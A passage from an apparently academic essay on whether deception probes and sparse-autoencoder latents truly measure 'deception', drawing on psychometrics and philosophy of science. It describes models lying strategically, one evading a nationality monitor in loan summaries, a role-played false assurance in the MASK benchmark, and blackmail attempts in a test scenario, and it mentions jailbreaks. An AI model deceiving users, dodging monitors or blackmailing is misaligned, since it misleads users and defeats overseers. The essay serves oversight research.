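We can add such mechanisms to the calculation. Suppose a search catches 90% of models that deceive in ways the auditors have thought of, and none that deceive in other ways. If half of all deceptive models deceive in those other ways, the true detection rate is 45%, and a clean result leaves a 2.8% chance of deception instead of 0.5%. Tests on model organisms would still show a 90% detection rate, because researchers can plant only the kinds of deception they have thought of.

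Stanford accepts some inferences beyond what we have observed. As *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?* explains, he limits his instrumentalism by distinguishing eliminative inferences from projective ones, which extend a pattern from known cases to similar ones. Auditors make a projective inference when they expect a probe that caught 90% of the lies in last month's customer conversations to catch about 90% this month. If they use the same figure for a new model with unknown goals, they also assume that the model has no new way to deceive.

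The same paper argues that an anti-realist who considers only unconceived alternatives leaves out some of the historical evidence. Auditors can likewise fail to test an alternative they know about. For example, researchers already know that models can use curved structures, but a search for a single deception direction could miss one.

Chakravartty (2007) compares Stanford's argument to the older pessimistic induction, which infers from the failure of past theories that current ones are probably false too. He thinks a good answer to the older argument would also answer Stanford's. He defends selective realism, which means believing only the best-supported parts of a theory and expecting those parts to survive when the rest changes. A selective realist could believe in a refusal direction that has passed many steering tests, whatever else researchers later find in the model. This is a good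 defence of the features auditors have found, but it gives them no reason to think they have found every feature.

*Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* (2019) denies that history shows there are unconceived alternatives in any particular field, but accepts that realists must provide evidence that such alternatives are unlikely. It argues that science may eventually produce that evidence. Interpretability researchers could start collecting it now. Whenever users or behavioural tests expose a deceptive model that nobody made deceptive on purpose, they could run the older searches on it and record whether those searches would have caught the deception.

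## When human safety concepts do not match the model's own distinctions

Running old searches on models newly found to be deceptive would show how often those searches fail. Even if realism were true and auditors had found every feature, a search could still fail because none of the features matched the concept they were looking for. Similarly, "fish" is a useful word, but a complete and correct family tree of animals has no branch that contains all the fish and nothing else, because a lungfish is more closely related to a cow than to a salmon.

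A model's internal ontology is the set of distinctions it uses. Training produces whatever distinctions help the model do well, and these need not include the ones people draw with "deception", "intent" or "harm". An audit that looks for a deception feature therefore assumes, in addition to the realist's five theses, that some feature or known combination of features corresponds to what the auditors mean by "deception".

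### Taking deception apart

In an ordinary lie, a speaker says something false, believes that it is false, and wants a listener to believe it. These parts can come apart. Consider four cases in which a model writes a false sentence:

- Honest error: a user asks when a bridge opened, and the model gives a wrong date that it learned in training.
- Fiction: a user asks for a story, and the model writes that a dragon burned down Paris.
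- Role-play on request: a user asks the model to play a spy, who tells a border guard that he sells carpets.
- Strategic lie: the model deletes a user's file by mistake and says the file was already missing, so that the user won't investigate.

| Case | The sentence is false | The model represents it as false | Someone in the text is trying to mislead | The model is trying to mislead its user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
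| Honest error | yes | no | no | no |
| Fiction | yes | yes | no | no |
| Role-play | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Strategic lie | yes | yes | yes | yes |

A model could have a separate internal variable for each of the last three columns, and each would match part of the concept of deception. A latent that tracks whether someone in the text is trying to mislead would probably be labeled "deception", because the texts that activate it most would be about spies and swindlers. An auditor who used it as an alarm would get warnings about spy novels. A latent for known falsehoods would also respond to the dragon, and it would miss a model that misled its user with a true statement, such as "no customers complained this month" when the complaints form was broken.

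The model might have no variable for the last column. It could represent that the user will investigate if she learns about the deletion and that an investigation would interrupt the task. These two facts could be enough to produce the lie.

Labelled examples help only if they separate the columns. Suppose auditors train a classifier on true, honest statements and strategic lies. Every column is "no" for the honest statements and "yes" for the lies, so a variable for any of the four would classify the examples perfectly. If the auditors add fiction and label it honest, they rule out both falsehood columns. If they also add role-play with the same label, only the last column fits. But they have to be sure that the role-play really is honest and the lies really are strategic.

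### Why agreed labels are hard to get

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have enough examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to cause a false belief to achieve something. A poker player's bluff is strategic because he bases it on what he expects his opponent to conclude, and he would act differently if he expected something else. An opossum that plays dead also misleads predators, but it does so by instinct.

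It can be hard to tell which of these a model resembles. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications and rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically, which the monitor did not catch. It may have planned to conceal its bias or acquired a habit of writing critically about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely because the training was so narrow, but researchers would have to test how the behaviour changes with the circumstances to find out.

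Role-play can also make it hard to tell whether a model is being dishonest. One prompt from MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, casts the model as an agent who guards secret documents and has reason to hide a security breach. The President asks whether the documents are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, which counts as dishonest under the MASK rules. But it also wrote stage directions about its posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked it to guess the job of whoever wrote such prompts, it often answered AI safety researcher. The question itself may have prompted that suspicion, so the answer doesn't show how the model interpreted the scene when it replied to the President.

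Prompts can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very difficult to get Gemini to say otherwise. By contrast, telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always ended the personas from MASK. If Gemini had come to believe that it was Qwen, its claim was an honest error, but a researcher who assumed that it still knew its real identity would label the claim a lie.

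To reduce these problems, researchers could look for known falsehoods, which are easier to produce than strategic lies, but they would still need to know what the model believes. They could label a model deceptive when its written reasoning states an intention to deceive, but this would miss models that deceive without writing it down. They could also train a false belief into a model, but they would then have to check that the model had adopted it. Smith and colleagues see more promise in studying models that take actions, because an action can contradict what a model says.

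An account of belief that follows Dennett complicates the division between realists and instrumentalists. On this account, a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as having that belief. If we know what an animal wants, we can often infer what it believes from what it does. We are much less sure what a language model wants, if it wants anything, so we may have to guess its beliefs and goals together. Several combinations may predict its behaviour equally well, and there may be no further fact about which is correct.

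Someone could be a realist about features and close to an instrumentalist about beliefs. She could accept that a direction exists and affects the output, but deny that the network alone determines whether the direction means "I believe this is false". Other philosophers hold that a belief requires an internal structure that represents what is believed. On their view, interpretability could in principle settle which labels are correct, but researchers would need to know which structures count as beliefs and which merely record what someone else believes.

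Even if everyone agreed on which replies to label as deceptive, those replies might not share a mechanism. Smith and colleagues imagine a model that is an enormous table of stored replies. Some replies would be lies by any behavioural standard, but the table would store them no differently from the rest. No real model could work entirely like this, but Smith and colleagues expect at least the habitual kinds of deception to have separate mechanisms with little in common.

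### The direct translator and the human simulator

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) show in *Eliciting latent knowledge* that a similar problem remains even when auditors ask only about physical facts. They imagine an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences keep the diamond safe, while others only make it look safe, for instance by tampering with the camera. To forecast the video correctly, the predictor has to take the tampering into account somehow. Christiano and colleagues want to train a second part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and report whether the diamond is still there.

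The predictor might not have a variable for whether the diamond is in the vault. It might instead have one for each point in space, recording what is there. A reporter could then check whether any point inside the vault contains the diamond. This is a simple case of ontology identification, which means finding how the variables in a model's picture of the world correspond to those in ours. In *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center describes learning this kind of mapping as the core difficulty. The mapping is easy here only because we already know what the predictor's variables mean.

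Let z be the predictor's internal state and v(z) the evidence that a human evaluator would see, including the predicted video. Two reporters are

direct translator: R(z) = T(z)

human simulator: R(z) = H(v(z))

The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into the human's and reads off the answer. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the evidence. If thieves replace the diamond with a convincing fake, the direct translator outputs "the diamond is gone," while the human simulator outputs "the diamond is safe."

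The training data comes from people, so it covers scenes that people can judge. Suppose they label 10,000 such scenes correctly. The translator's answer T(z) and the simulator's answer H(v(z)) agree on every scene, so both reporters have the same training loss. If the labellers make mistakes in 100 scenes, the translator disagrees with those 100 labels, while a perfect simulator reproduces the mistakes and matches every label. More labels of the same kind would not favour the translator.

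One proposed fix rewards reporters whose answers change when the predictor's state changes, since a reporter that simulates a human uses only what a person would see. In *ELK prize results*, the Alignment Research Center gives a counterexample in which a reporter could use the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations compatible with the evidence. Its answers would vary, but they wouldn't report the predictor's information about the actual situation.

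A realist can object that the simulator ignores information the predictor has about the diamond. She could test for this by changing that information without changing the predicted video, and seeing whether the reporter's answer changed. But she would need to know which variables to change, and finding them is the original problem. For an instrumentalist, the two reporters are equally good on every scene that people can check. He still needs a reason to trust one of them on the scenes that nobody can check, which are the ones auditors wanted a reporter for.

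### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The translation would be much easier if a model's concepts were already close to ours. The alignment researcher John Wentworth has proposed a reason to expect this, the natural abstraction hypothesis. He suggests that most physical systems have short summaries that are enough to predict their effects at a distance, that everyday human concepts largely correspond to these summaries, and that many kinds of learning system will discover them because they are so useful for prediction. For example, a litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but someone across the room needs only a few numbers, such as temperature and pressure, to predict how it will affect her, because the other details make almost no difference at that distance.

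If the hypothesis is true, a capable predictor will probably have something like our concept of a diamond. Bricken and colleagues found similar latents in different language models, which is some evidence for convergence. However, language models learn from text that people wrote, so they could pick up human concepts from it even if a system that learned some other way would not.

AlphaZero provides a better test because it learned chess by playing against itself, without human supervision. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from AlphaZero that seem to go beyond what chess players already knew. They then showed positions illustrating these concepts to four top grandmasters, and all four improved at solving such positions.

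This counts against the idea that experts already have every concept useful for good prediction, but it supports the weaker hypothesis that people can learn the concepts they lack. Four players are a small sample, and chess is much simpler than the world. Solving the positions also doesn't prove that a grandmaster has learned AlphaZero's concept, because he may have found a different pattern that leads to the same moves.

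Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts. They propose inventing words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for precise human concepts that people want to teach machines. A useful word would be general enough to apply in many contexts but specific enough to convey precise information. They demonstrate this with one new word that controls the length of a model's responses and another that makes the responses more varied. These examples show that a new word can give people control over a model, but they are weaker evidence that models have concepts we lack, because we can already talk about length and variety.

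Whether a bluff in a game counts as deception depends partly on human rules, so a summary of the physical facts may not classify it as we do. A defender of natural abstractions could answer that predicting people requires understanding when they mislead each other. But it also helps to represent what a person would believe. In the vault example, "the diamond is there" and "a person would think the diamond is there" could both be natural abstractions, so we can't use the natural abstraction hypothesis to determine which one the reporter has learned to use.

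### Harmfulness and refusal

Auditors may also use one word for two things that a model represents separately. For example, a model's internal signal for refusal may differ from its signal for harm. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this on two Llama models and one Qwen model. They compared activations at the last token of the user's request with activations a few tokens later, after the formatting markers that separate the request from the model's reply.

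They first averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it accepted. For a new activation h, they then computed

s(h) = cos(h, average for refused harmful) − cos(h, average for accepted harmless)

where cos is the cosine similarity. A positive score means that h is closer to the refused harmful requests. The informative cases were harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the request, the activations mostly grouped by whether the request was harmful. After the formatting markers, they grouped by whether the model refused. Removing those markers also weakened refusal, most of all in Llama 3, which then refused 59% of harmful requests instead of 96%.

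Zhao and colleagues extracted a direction from each position. Steering along either one could make a model refuse harmless requests. To tell the two directions apart, they took harmless requests, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, and added a question about whether the request could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to yes, while steering along the refusal direction still produced "No". This is good evidence that the directions do different things, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgement of harm unchanged, because we might also expect "No" from a model steered toward refusal.

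Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal while leaving much of the harmfulness signal in place, and that training models to accept harmful requests hardly changed the harmfulness signal. An auditor who looked only at refusal might wrongly conclude that a jailbroken model had failed to recognise a dangerous request. Zhao and colleagues also built a detector from the harmfulness signal, and it performed about as well as, or better than, Llama Guard 3 8B, a model trained specifically to detect unsafe content.

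Even "harmfulness" may combine several distinctions the model makes. The harmfulness directions varied more across risk categories than the refusal directions did, which would make sense if the model distinguished several kinds of harm but refused them all in the same way.

### What a model can put into words

Anthropic's researchers have found a way to read some of a model's concepts as words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), they measured how a small change to an activation affects what the model says, now or later in the text. For an activation h at some layer, they averaged this effect over 1,000 texts:

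J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h_final is the activation at the last layer, from which the model chooses its next token. The researchers multiply an activation by J, and then by the matrix that normally turns final activations into token scores, to get a list of words that the activation disposes the model to say. They call this tool the Jacobian lens.

The words that the lens lists for an activation often play a part in the model's reasoning. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the list included "spider", although neither the prompt nor the answer contained the word. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. In 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time. A defender of natural abstractions can cite this as evidence that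 the model reasons with something close to human concepts. However, the lens can only describe an activation in words from the model's vocabulary, so it would not show that a concept was alien.

These word directions account for at most 10% of the variation in activations. Much of the rest seems to be low-level tracking of syntax, so we can't conclude that it consists of thoughts the model cannot express. The model can also put information into words when a task requires it. When it continued a text with lines of roughly equal length, it broke its lines in about the right place, although no numbers appeared on the lens's list. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared, and changing them changed the model's answer but not where it broke its lines.

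The model can therefore use information without using the words for it, even when it could report that information. The researchers warn that a harmful behaviour could work the same way if training had made it automatic enough, and they don't claim that monitoring these words is sufficient. The lens also has only one direction per token, so "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads, appears as two separate words. Some concepts may have no recognisable name on the list.

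Even a clear word can have several meanings. "Fake" appeared when a model decided to invent a software bug and present it as real, when a model read search results that an auditor had fabricated, and when a model seemed to suspect that a blackmail scenario was a test. The word seems to refer to the model's own fabrication in the first case, but to what the model was reading in the other two. In the blackmail scenario, the researchers removed "fake", "fictional" and related words from the model's activations, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. An auditor who treated "fake" as a deception feature and suppressed it could therefore make a model behave worse.

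The lens might still help with the labelling problem. When Sonnet 4.5 was about to speak as a character other than Claude, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often ranked high on the lens's list, but not when it spoke as itself. Auditors could look for these words when a model assures the President that his documents are safe. If they appeared, the assurance would look more like fiction than a lie. If they didn't, the model might be lying, or it might represent the pretence in a way that the lens cannot show as a word.

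## Whether a feature measures the concept it is named after

A researcher who labels a latent "deception" claims that it measures deception, just as a psychologist who calls a questionnaire an anxiety scale claims that it measures anxiety. Nobody can observe anxiety directly, so psychologists have spent decades working out what evidence would justify the name, and they still disagree about whether the traits their tests are meant to measure exist. They call an attribute like anxiety a construct. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the construct it is named after.

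An airline can check a pilot aptitude test by comparing the scores of the pilots it hires with how well they later fly. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) called this criterion-oriented validation, because it relies on an independent measure of what the tester wants to predict. A deception latent has no comparable criterion, since researchers often can't agree on which of a model's statements are strategic lies.

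### Three accounts of validity

Cronbach and Meehl proposed that a construct gets its meaning from a nomological network, a set of predicted relations between constructs and observations. A network for anxiety might predict that anxious people sleep badly and that their scores rise before an exam, but that their vocabularies are normal. A questionnaire gains support when its scores fit these predictions. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) points out that this account doesn't require anxiety to exist as a thing inside the person. A realist can use the same network and treat its success as evidence that anxiety does exist.

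For a deception latent, the predictions might be that it is active when the model lies to its user, that it is inactive on sarcasm and fiction, and that steering with it makes lies more common. Mechanistic Validity, an online framework whose pages name no author, applies standards from philosophy, psychology, neuroscience and pharmacology to claims about the insides of neural networks. Its *Case Study* on SAEs uses deception as an example. The usual evidence for the label is that the latent is most active on deceptive texts, but this is circular if researchers chose the label by reading those texts. Steering works for some latents, but researchers rarely test whether a latent stays inactive on related texts. The case study therefore calls the network of predictions for SAE latents "thin".

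The case study also claims, too strongly, that nobody has compared SAE latents with what other methods find. Chanin and colleagues compared first-letter latents with probes, which is how they discovered that the "starts with S" latent missed "short". The framework's verdicts are not entirely consistent. One page says that no published interpretability work has reached the top tier, but another places the work on modular addition there, within the limits of toy models. The same list places SAE latents and probes in the lowest tier.

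On Samuel Messick and Michael Kane's account, as Freiesleben describes it, researchers have to justify each interpretation and use of a test's scores, rather than the test itself. If an auditor uses a deception latent to choose 500 conversations for people to read, she needs evidence that those conversations contain more lies than a random sample of 500 would. If she uses it to certify that a model is honest, she needs evidence that it misses almost no lies. A latent could be good enough for choosing conversations but miss too many lies to be used for certification.

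This account is the closest to instrumentalism. Critics object that it makes validity too broad, because Messick included even the ethical consequences of using a test. Freiesleben adds that it does little to help researchers work out what a complex construct means. An auditor following it could justify several uses of a latent without deciding whether "deception" includes misleading true statements.

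On the realist account in *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004), a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. A thermometer meets this condition because heat makes the liquid inside it expand. For a deception latent to meet it, deception by the model must be real and must cause the latent's value to change. If a model always lied in formal wording and told the truth in casual wording, a latent that responds to formal wording would correlate perfectly with lying but still fail the condition.

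In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), Borsboom and colleagues argued that the statistical models behind modern tests make sense only if the attributes being measured are real. But they also argued that a model of differences between people doesn't show that an attribute has the same causal role within each person. Auditors face a similar problem. Suppose that, in a sample of 50 language models, those with higher average readings on a deception probe lie more often. Each model's reading might still be the same whether or not it is lying, in which case the probe couldn't detect individual lies.

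*Valid for What?* questions whether a causal account can make validity independent of context. A score usually has several causes, and their importance depends on where people use the test. In customer-service conversations, a latent might vary mainly because the model sometimes misleads customers, while in a collection of novels it might vary mainly because some plots involve swindlers. We would therefore have to specify the context in which the latent measures deception, which brings back part of Messick and Kane's account.

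Feature realism doesn't establish construct validity, meaning that a feature measures the concept it is named after. A direction can exist, and the network can use it, even when its label is wrong. Instrumentalists need construct validity too, because a feature that predicts fiction very well is still a bad tool for catching lies.

### Factor rotation

Psychologists often infer attributes from the correlations between tests, using a method called factor analysis. It treats the scores x as weighted sums of a few hidden factors f, plus an error e for each test:

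x = Λf + e

The matrix Λ contains the weights, called loadings. If the scores and factors each have a variance of 1, and the factors and errors are all uncorrelated, the predicted correlation between two different tests is the matching entry of ΛΛᵀ. Now take any orthogonal matrix R, which rotates or reflects the axes without changing lengths or angles, so that RRᵀ is the identity matrix. Then

(ΛR)(ΛR)ᵀ = ΛRRᵀΛᵀ = ΛΛᵀ

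The new loadings predict exactly the same correlations. For example, suppose a group of people take two verbal tests and two maths tests. Here are two ways to describe the results:

| | General ability | Leaning towards words | Verbal ability | Maths ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loadings of each verbal test | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| Loadings of each maths test | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.14 | 0.71 |

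If the scores are described by general ability and a leaning towards words, the correlation between the two verbal tests is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, and the correlation between a verbal and a maths test is 0.6² − 0.4² = 0.20. If they are described by verbal and maths ability, the correlations are 0.71² + 0.14² and 2 × 0.71 × 0.14, which also come to 0.52 and 0.20. Giving these four tests to more people would not favour either description, because both give the same value for every correlation.

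Psychologists often choose the rotation in which each test depends mainly on one factor, because this makes the factors easier to name. Sparsity has a similar role in an SAE. For any rotation R, the reconstruction Df stays the same if we replace D with DR and f with Rᵀf, so reconstruction error alone can't determine the directions. The ReLU and the sparsity penalty narrow the choice through a preference for few active latents, which researchers built in. In the coloured-shapes example, that preference selected the nine colour-shape combinations over the three colours and three shapes.

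A realist can defend sparsity as a hypothesis about how networks work. If the real features are sparse, a sparse solution is more likely to match them. She then needs evidence for the hypothesis that is independent of the fit, such as the effect of changing one factor while leaving the other alone, which psychologists can seldom do with a person's verbal ability.

### Nonsense items and untrained networks

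Standard validation checks can also give good results when there is nothing to measure. In one study from *Rethinking Traditional Methods of Survey Validation* (2017), Andrew Maul took items from a survey about whether people can change their intelligence and replaced "intelligence" with the meaningless word "gavagai". The results looked favourable on the usual checks, which test whether a person's answers to different items are consistent, whether factor analysis gives a tidy result, and whether the scores correlate with other measures.

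Nobody has beliefs about how much gavagai they have, but some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey, and this habit alone could make their answers consistent. Maul concluded that researchers should treat the existence of an attribute as a hypothesis that could be false. The checks he used were very unlikely to refute the hypothesis that gavagai exists.

Maul's result resembles the high label scores that Heap and colleagues found for random networks. The comparison is imperfect because a latent in a random network may detect the word in its label, whereas no answer in Maul's survey was about gavagai.

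Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared trained and untrained SAEs for image models. Most of the interpretability metrics they tested couldn't reliably distinguish the two. The only ones that could were their own, which test latents against labelled concepts and pairs of artificial images that differ in exactly one attribute. A latent for that attribute has to respond to the change, and an arbitrary one probably won't.

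*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, treats every description of a latent as a hypothesis and recommends testing what the description predicts. A latent described as "plural nouns" should stay active when a researcher replaces "dogs" with "tables", but one described as the word "dogs" needn't. The survey also warns that finding the same latent in several SAEs doesn't validate its meaning. Similarly, Maul's respondents might have given consistent answers a second time, but this wouldn't have shown what their answers measured.

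### Comparing concepts and methods

To check whether scores depend more on the concept or on the method, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske (1959) recommended measuring several concepts with several methods and putting all the correlations in one table, which they called a multitrait-multimethod matrix. Different measures of the same concept should agree (convergent validity), and measures of different concepts should agree less (discriminant validity).

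Suppose researchers have a probe and a latent for deception and a probe and a latent for fiction, and they record all four values on 1,000 conversations. With invented numbers, the correlations might be:

| | Deception probe | Fiction probe | Deception latent | Fiction latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception probe | 1 | | | |
| Fiction probe | 0.60 | 1 | | |
| Deception latent | 0.35 | 0.20 | 1 | |
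| Fiction latent | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 1 |

The deception probe correlates more strongly with the fiction probe (0.60) than with the deception latent (0.35). Deception and fiction may be related, since both often involve known falsehoods. But a relation between the concepts should also appear when each is measured with a different method, and the correlation is then only 0.20.

We can estimate how much the method contributes if we assume that each score is a sum of independent parts. One part is common to all four measures, and the others are specific to the method, the concept and the individual measure. Their shares of the variance are

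common = 0.20

method = 0.60 − 0.20 = 0.40

concept = 0.35 − 0.20 = 0.15

individual measure = 1 − 0.75 = 0.25

Even if the whole common part reflects a real relation between deception and fiction, the concepts account for only 35% of the variance and the method for 40%. The probes might agree because the researchers got both sets of training examples by telling the model to make something up, and both probes learned to detect that instruction. An auditor who saw only the positive correlation between the deception probe and the latent might take it as confirmation of both.

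Mechanistic Validity's *Construct Validity* (2026) applies Campbell and Fiske's test to circuits. Its text requires two methods' results for the same circuit to agree more than one method's results for different circuits. But its formula uses different methods' results for different circuits as the baseline. Our table would pass the formula, because 0.35 is more than 0.20, but fail the requirement in the text.

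Under a sensible rule on the same page, an intervention and an analysis of the weights count as independent methods, but two kinds of ablation don't, because they share too many assumptions. A probe and a latent are both computed from the same activations, so strong agreement between them would be weaker evidence than agreement between either one and a model's behaviour.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied this kind of analysis to behavioural tests. They ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks, excluded eight benchmarks that had technical problems or barely separated the models, and compared how the rest ranked the models. Benchmarks for the same safety concept often agreed only weakly, and some pairs within bias, refusal and unsafe-content detection had correlations that were around zero or negative.

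They then tested whether two benchmarks agree more when they share a concept or when they share a scoring format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by a language model. In a regression on both, sharing a format had twice the effect of sharing a concept (0.275 compared with 0.138). When they sorted the formats into two groups, those graded by a language model and all others, the effect of sharing a format rose to 0.526 and sharing a concept no longer increased agreement.

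BBQ, a widely reported bias benchmark, includes questions such as which of two people is strong when the text doesn't say. A biased model may pick the man, but so may a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy scores on BBQ correlated more with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. They don't conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made, because a concept like bias may have several parts that don't always occur together. But a name that covers several unrelated parts is a problem for a regulator who sees only one score. These tests don't use features, so the problem doesn't come from realism or instrumentalism about features.

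Latents can fail in the same way. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* examined latents that were more active on reasoning than on other text. Inserting a few associated words into text that contained no reasoning activated between 45% and 90% of these latents, depending on the model, layer and dataset. For the rest, the researchers used a language model to help find texts without reasoning that activated the latent and paraphrases of reasoning that did not. A latent can therefore seem to measure reasoning because it detects words that often accompany reasoning.

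### Measurement invariance

A test may measure the right concept in one group and still give misleading comparisons with another. Measurement invariance is the condition that an instrument relates to the attribute in the same way in each group. In symbols,

P(score | attribute, group) = P(score | attribute)

so that once we know how much of the attribute someone has, their group tells us nothing more about their score. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too high on carpet violates this condition if one group weighs itself on carpet and the other on tiles.

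Suppose a deception probe averages 0.2 on a model's honest replies and 1.2 on its lies. After the model is trained further, the averages are 0.7 and 1.7. The probe separates lies from honest replies as well as before, but every reading has gone up by 0.5. If the model lies in 10% of conversations before and after the training, its average reading rises from 0.3 to 0.8. An auditor who used the old averages to interpret 0.8 would conclude that the model now lies in 60% of conversations.

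In factor analysis, comparing two groups' averages requires the same loadings and baseline in both. Mechanistic Validity's *Measurement Validity* (2026) includes invariance among its criteria and warns that a measure calibrated on GPT-2 Small may give misleading results on GPT-2 Medium, because differences in outputs change with model size. Invariance can also fail within one model if the groups are different kinds of text. For example, the "starts with S" latent related differently to the letter S for "short" than for other words.

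To test a deception probe for invariance, researchers need cases, identified without the probe, in which two models deceive to the same degree. A realist has to explain what "the same degree" means for two networks that may have different features. An instrumentalist can choose a behavioural standard, such as the number of lies that a panel of readers identifies, but the test would then show invariance only for deception that the panel can recognise.

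### What researchers can do with a network

Freiesleben recommends nomological networks for language models because they require fewer commitments than Borsboom's causal account. Under the causal account, researchers can say that a benchmark measures reasoning only if they show that the model has reasoning as an internal attribute and that this attribute causes the scores. Interpretability researchers have found mechanisms mostly for narrower things, such as addition or the Golden Gate Bridge. Freiesleben thinks these findings give a realist partial support, but not enough for a capability as complex as reasoning.

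He wants researchers to write down the network before they build the test. In his example, reasoning scores should rise with working memory scores but be unrelated to emotional intelligence. If the results don't match these predictions, either the test or the network could be wrong, and he would usually suspect the test. Taking the network from human psychology keeps "reasoning" close to its ordinary meaning, but human psychology may be a poor guide to language models.

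Auditors could do the same for deception. They might predict that a deception latent will be more active on strategic lies than on honest errors, fiction or role-play, and that formal wording won't affect it. Mechanistic Validity would also require them to choose a metric, a threshold and a dataset in advance. For example, auditors could commit to dropping the label unless the latent is active on at least 80% of 200 strategic lies and at most 5% of 200 role-plays. Labeling a latent from its most active texts involves no such test.

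Borsboom objects to nomological networks because even large correlations are not enough to show that a test measures its intended concept, and because few psychological terms have a network rich enough to identify them. Freiesleben replies that researchers can easily test one language model on many more tasks than any person would tolerate. He also argues that if a causal attribute exists, it should produce the predicted correlations, so a valid measure must at least fit the network. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, argues that the construct validity of many popular psychological measures is unknown because few researchers test them against a nomological network.

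A psychologist's subject remembers earlier conversations, but an interpretability researcher can run the same model from the same starting point as often as she likes and change one thing at a time. She could tell the model that the user will check its work, then run it again without that sentence and see whether the latent changes along with the lie. She could also steer the model with the latent and count how often it lies. Borsboom's causal condition is therefore easier to test on a language model than on a person, even if Freiesleben is right that it is harder to assume for a model.

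These experiments can still mislead. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one region of the bird's brain immediately disrupts its song, but the song recovers after permanent damage to that region. Suddenly silencing the region also disturbs other regions, so the experiment exaggerates the silenced region's own role. In language models, ablating a component can instead understate its role, because later components sometimes partly compensate for the loss.

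A researcher who varies whether a model deceives also needs an independent way to recognise deception, so that she can check whether she has succeeded. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* describes the connection between a model's intentions and its internal features as an open problem that could prevent a reliable detector even if interpretability made much more progress.

SAEs and transcoders are also harder to trust than questionnaires because they learn their latents from the activations they are supposed to measure, whereas a psychologist writes the questions before seeing the answers. Transformer Circuits Thread, which publishes Anthropic's interpretability research, gives an example with a toy model that only computes absolute values. When one input appeared many times in the training data, the transcoder learned a latent that was active on that input and produced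 the right output for it, even though the model itself did nothing special with the input. The researchers could tell that the latent was spurious because they knew exactly what the model computed, which nobody knows for a large language model.

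## Whether concept probes work beyond their training data

Nobody can check a probe against a full account of what a large language model computes, but researchers can test it on cases unlike its training examples. Suppose auditors train a deception probe on false answers about geography, and it then catches a model lying about insider trading. They might conclude that the probe has found the variable the model itself uses to keep track of its lies. Their argument is:

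1. If a probe reads the model's own variable for lying, it will work on new kinds of lie.
2. If it reads something that merely went along with lying in the training data, it will fail on lies that lack this correlate.
3. The probe works on new kinds of lie.
4. So it reads the model's own variable for lying.

The conclusion follows only if the new lies have none of the correlates of lying that the probe might have learned instead. If all the lies about geography and trading are shorter than the honest answers, a probe that detects short answers will pass. Researchers also use premise 1 in reverse, inferring from a probe's failure that it never found the model's variable. But a probe can fail for other reasons: researchers may have chosen the wrong layer or threshold, or the variable may behave differently in a new context.

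*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that a model that lies only when it won't get caught, and keeps its story consistent, probably has to represent both the truth and the fact that it is hiding it. The essay makes an exception for a model that has learned to answer "No" by reflex when asked whether it is misaligned. It also says that researchers have hardly explored how to be confident in a probe outside its training distribution.

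### Truth, negation and obedience

In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained a classifier on a language model's activations to tell true statements from false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that probes of this kind can fail on negated statements. This could happen if a probe learned to detect whether a city and country belong together. It would correctly label "Paris is in France" true and "Paris is in Japan" false, but it would also wrongly label "Paris is not in France" true and "Paris is not in Japan" false.

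Marks and Tegmark (2024) reported that a direction in a model's activations separates true from false statements across several datasets. Training on both ordinary and negated statements keeps truth from correlating with whether the paired terms in a statement match, but other correlates may remain. For example, true statements are usually more probable as text, a possible confound that Marks and Tegmark tested for.

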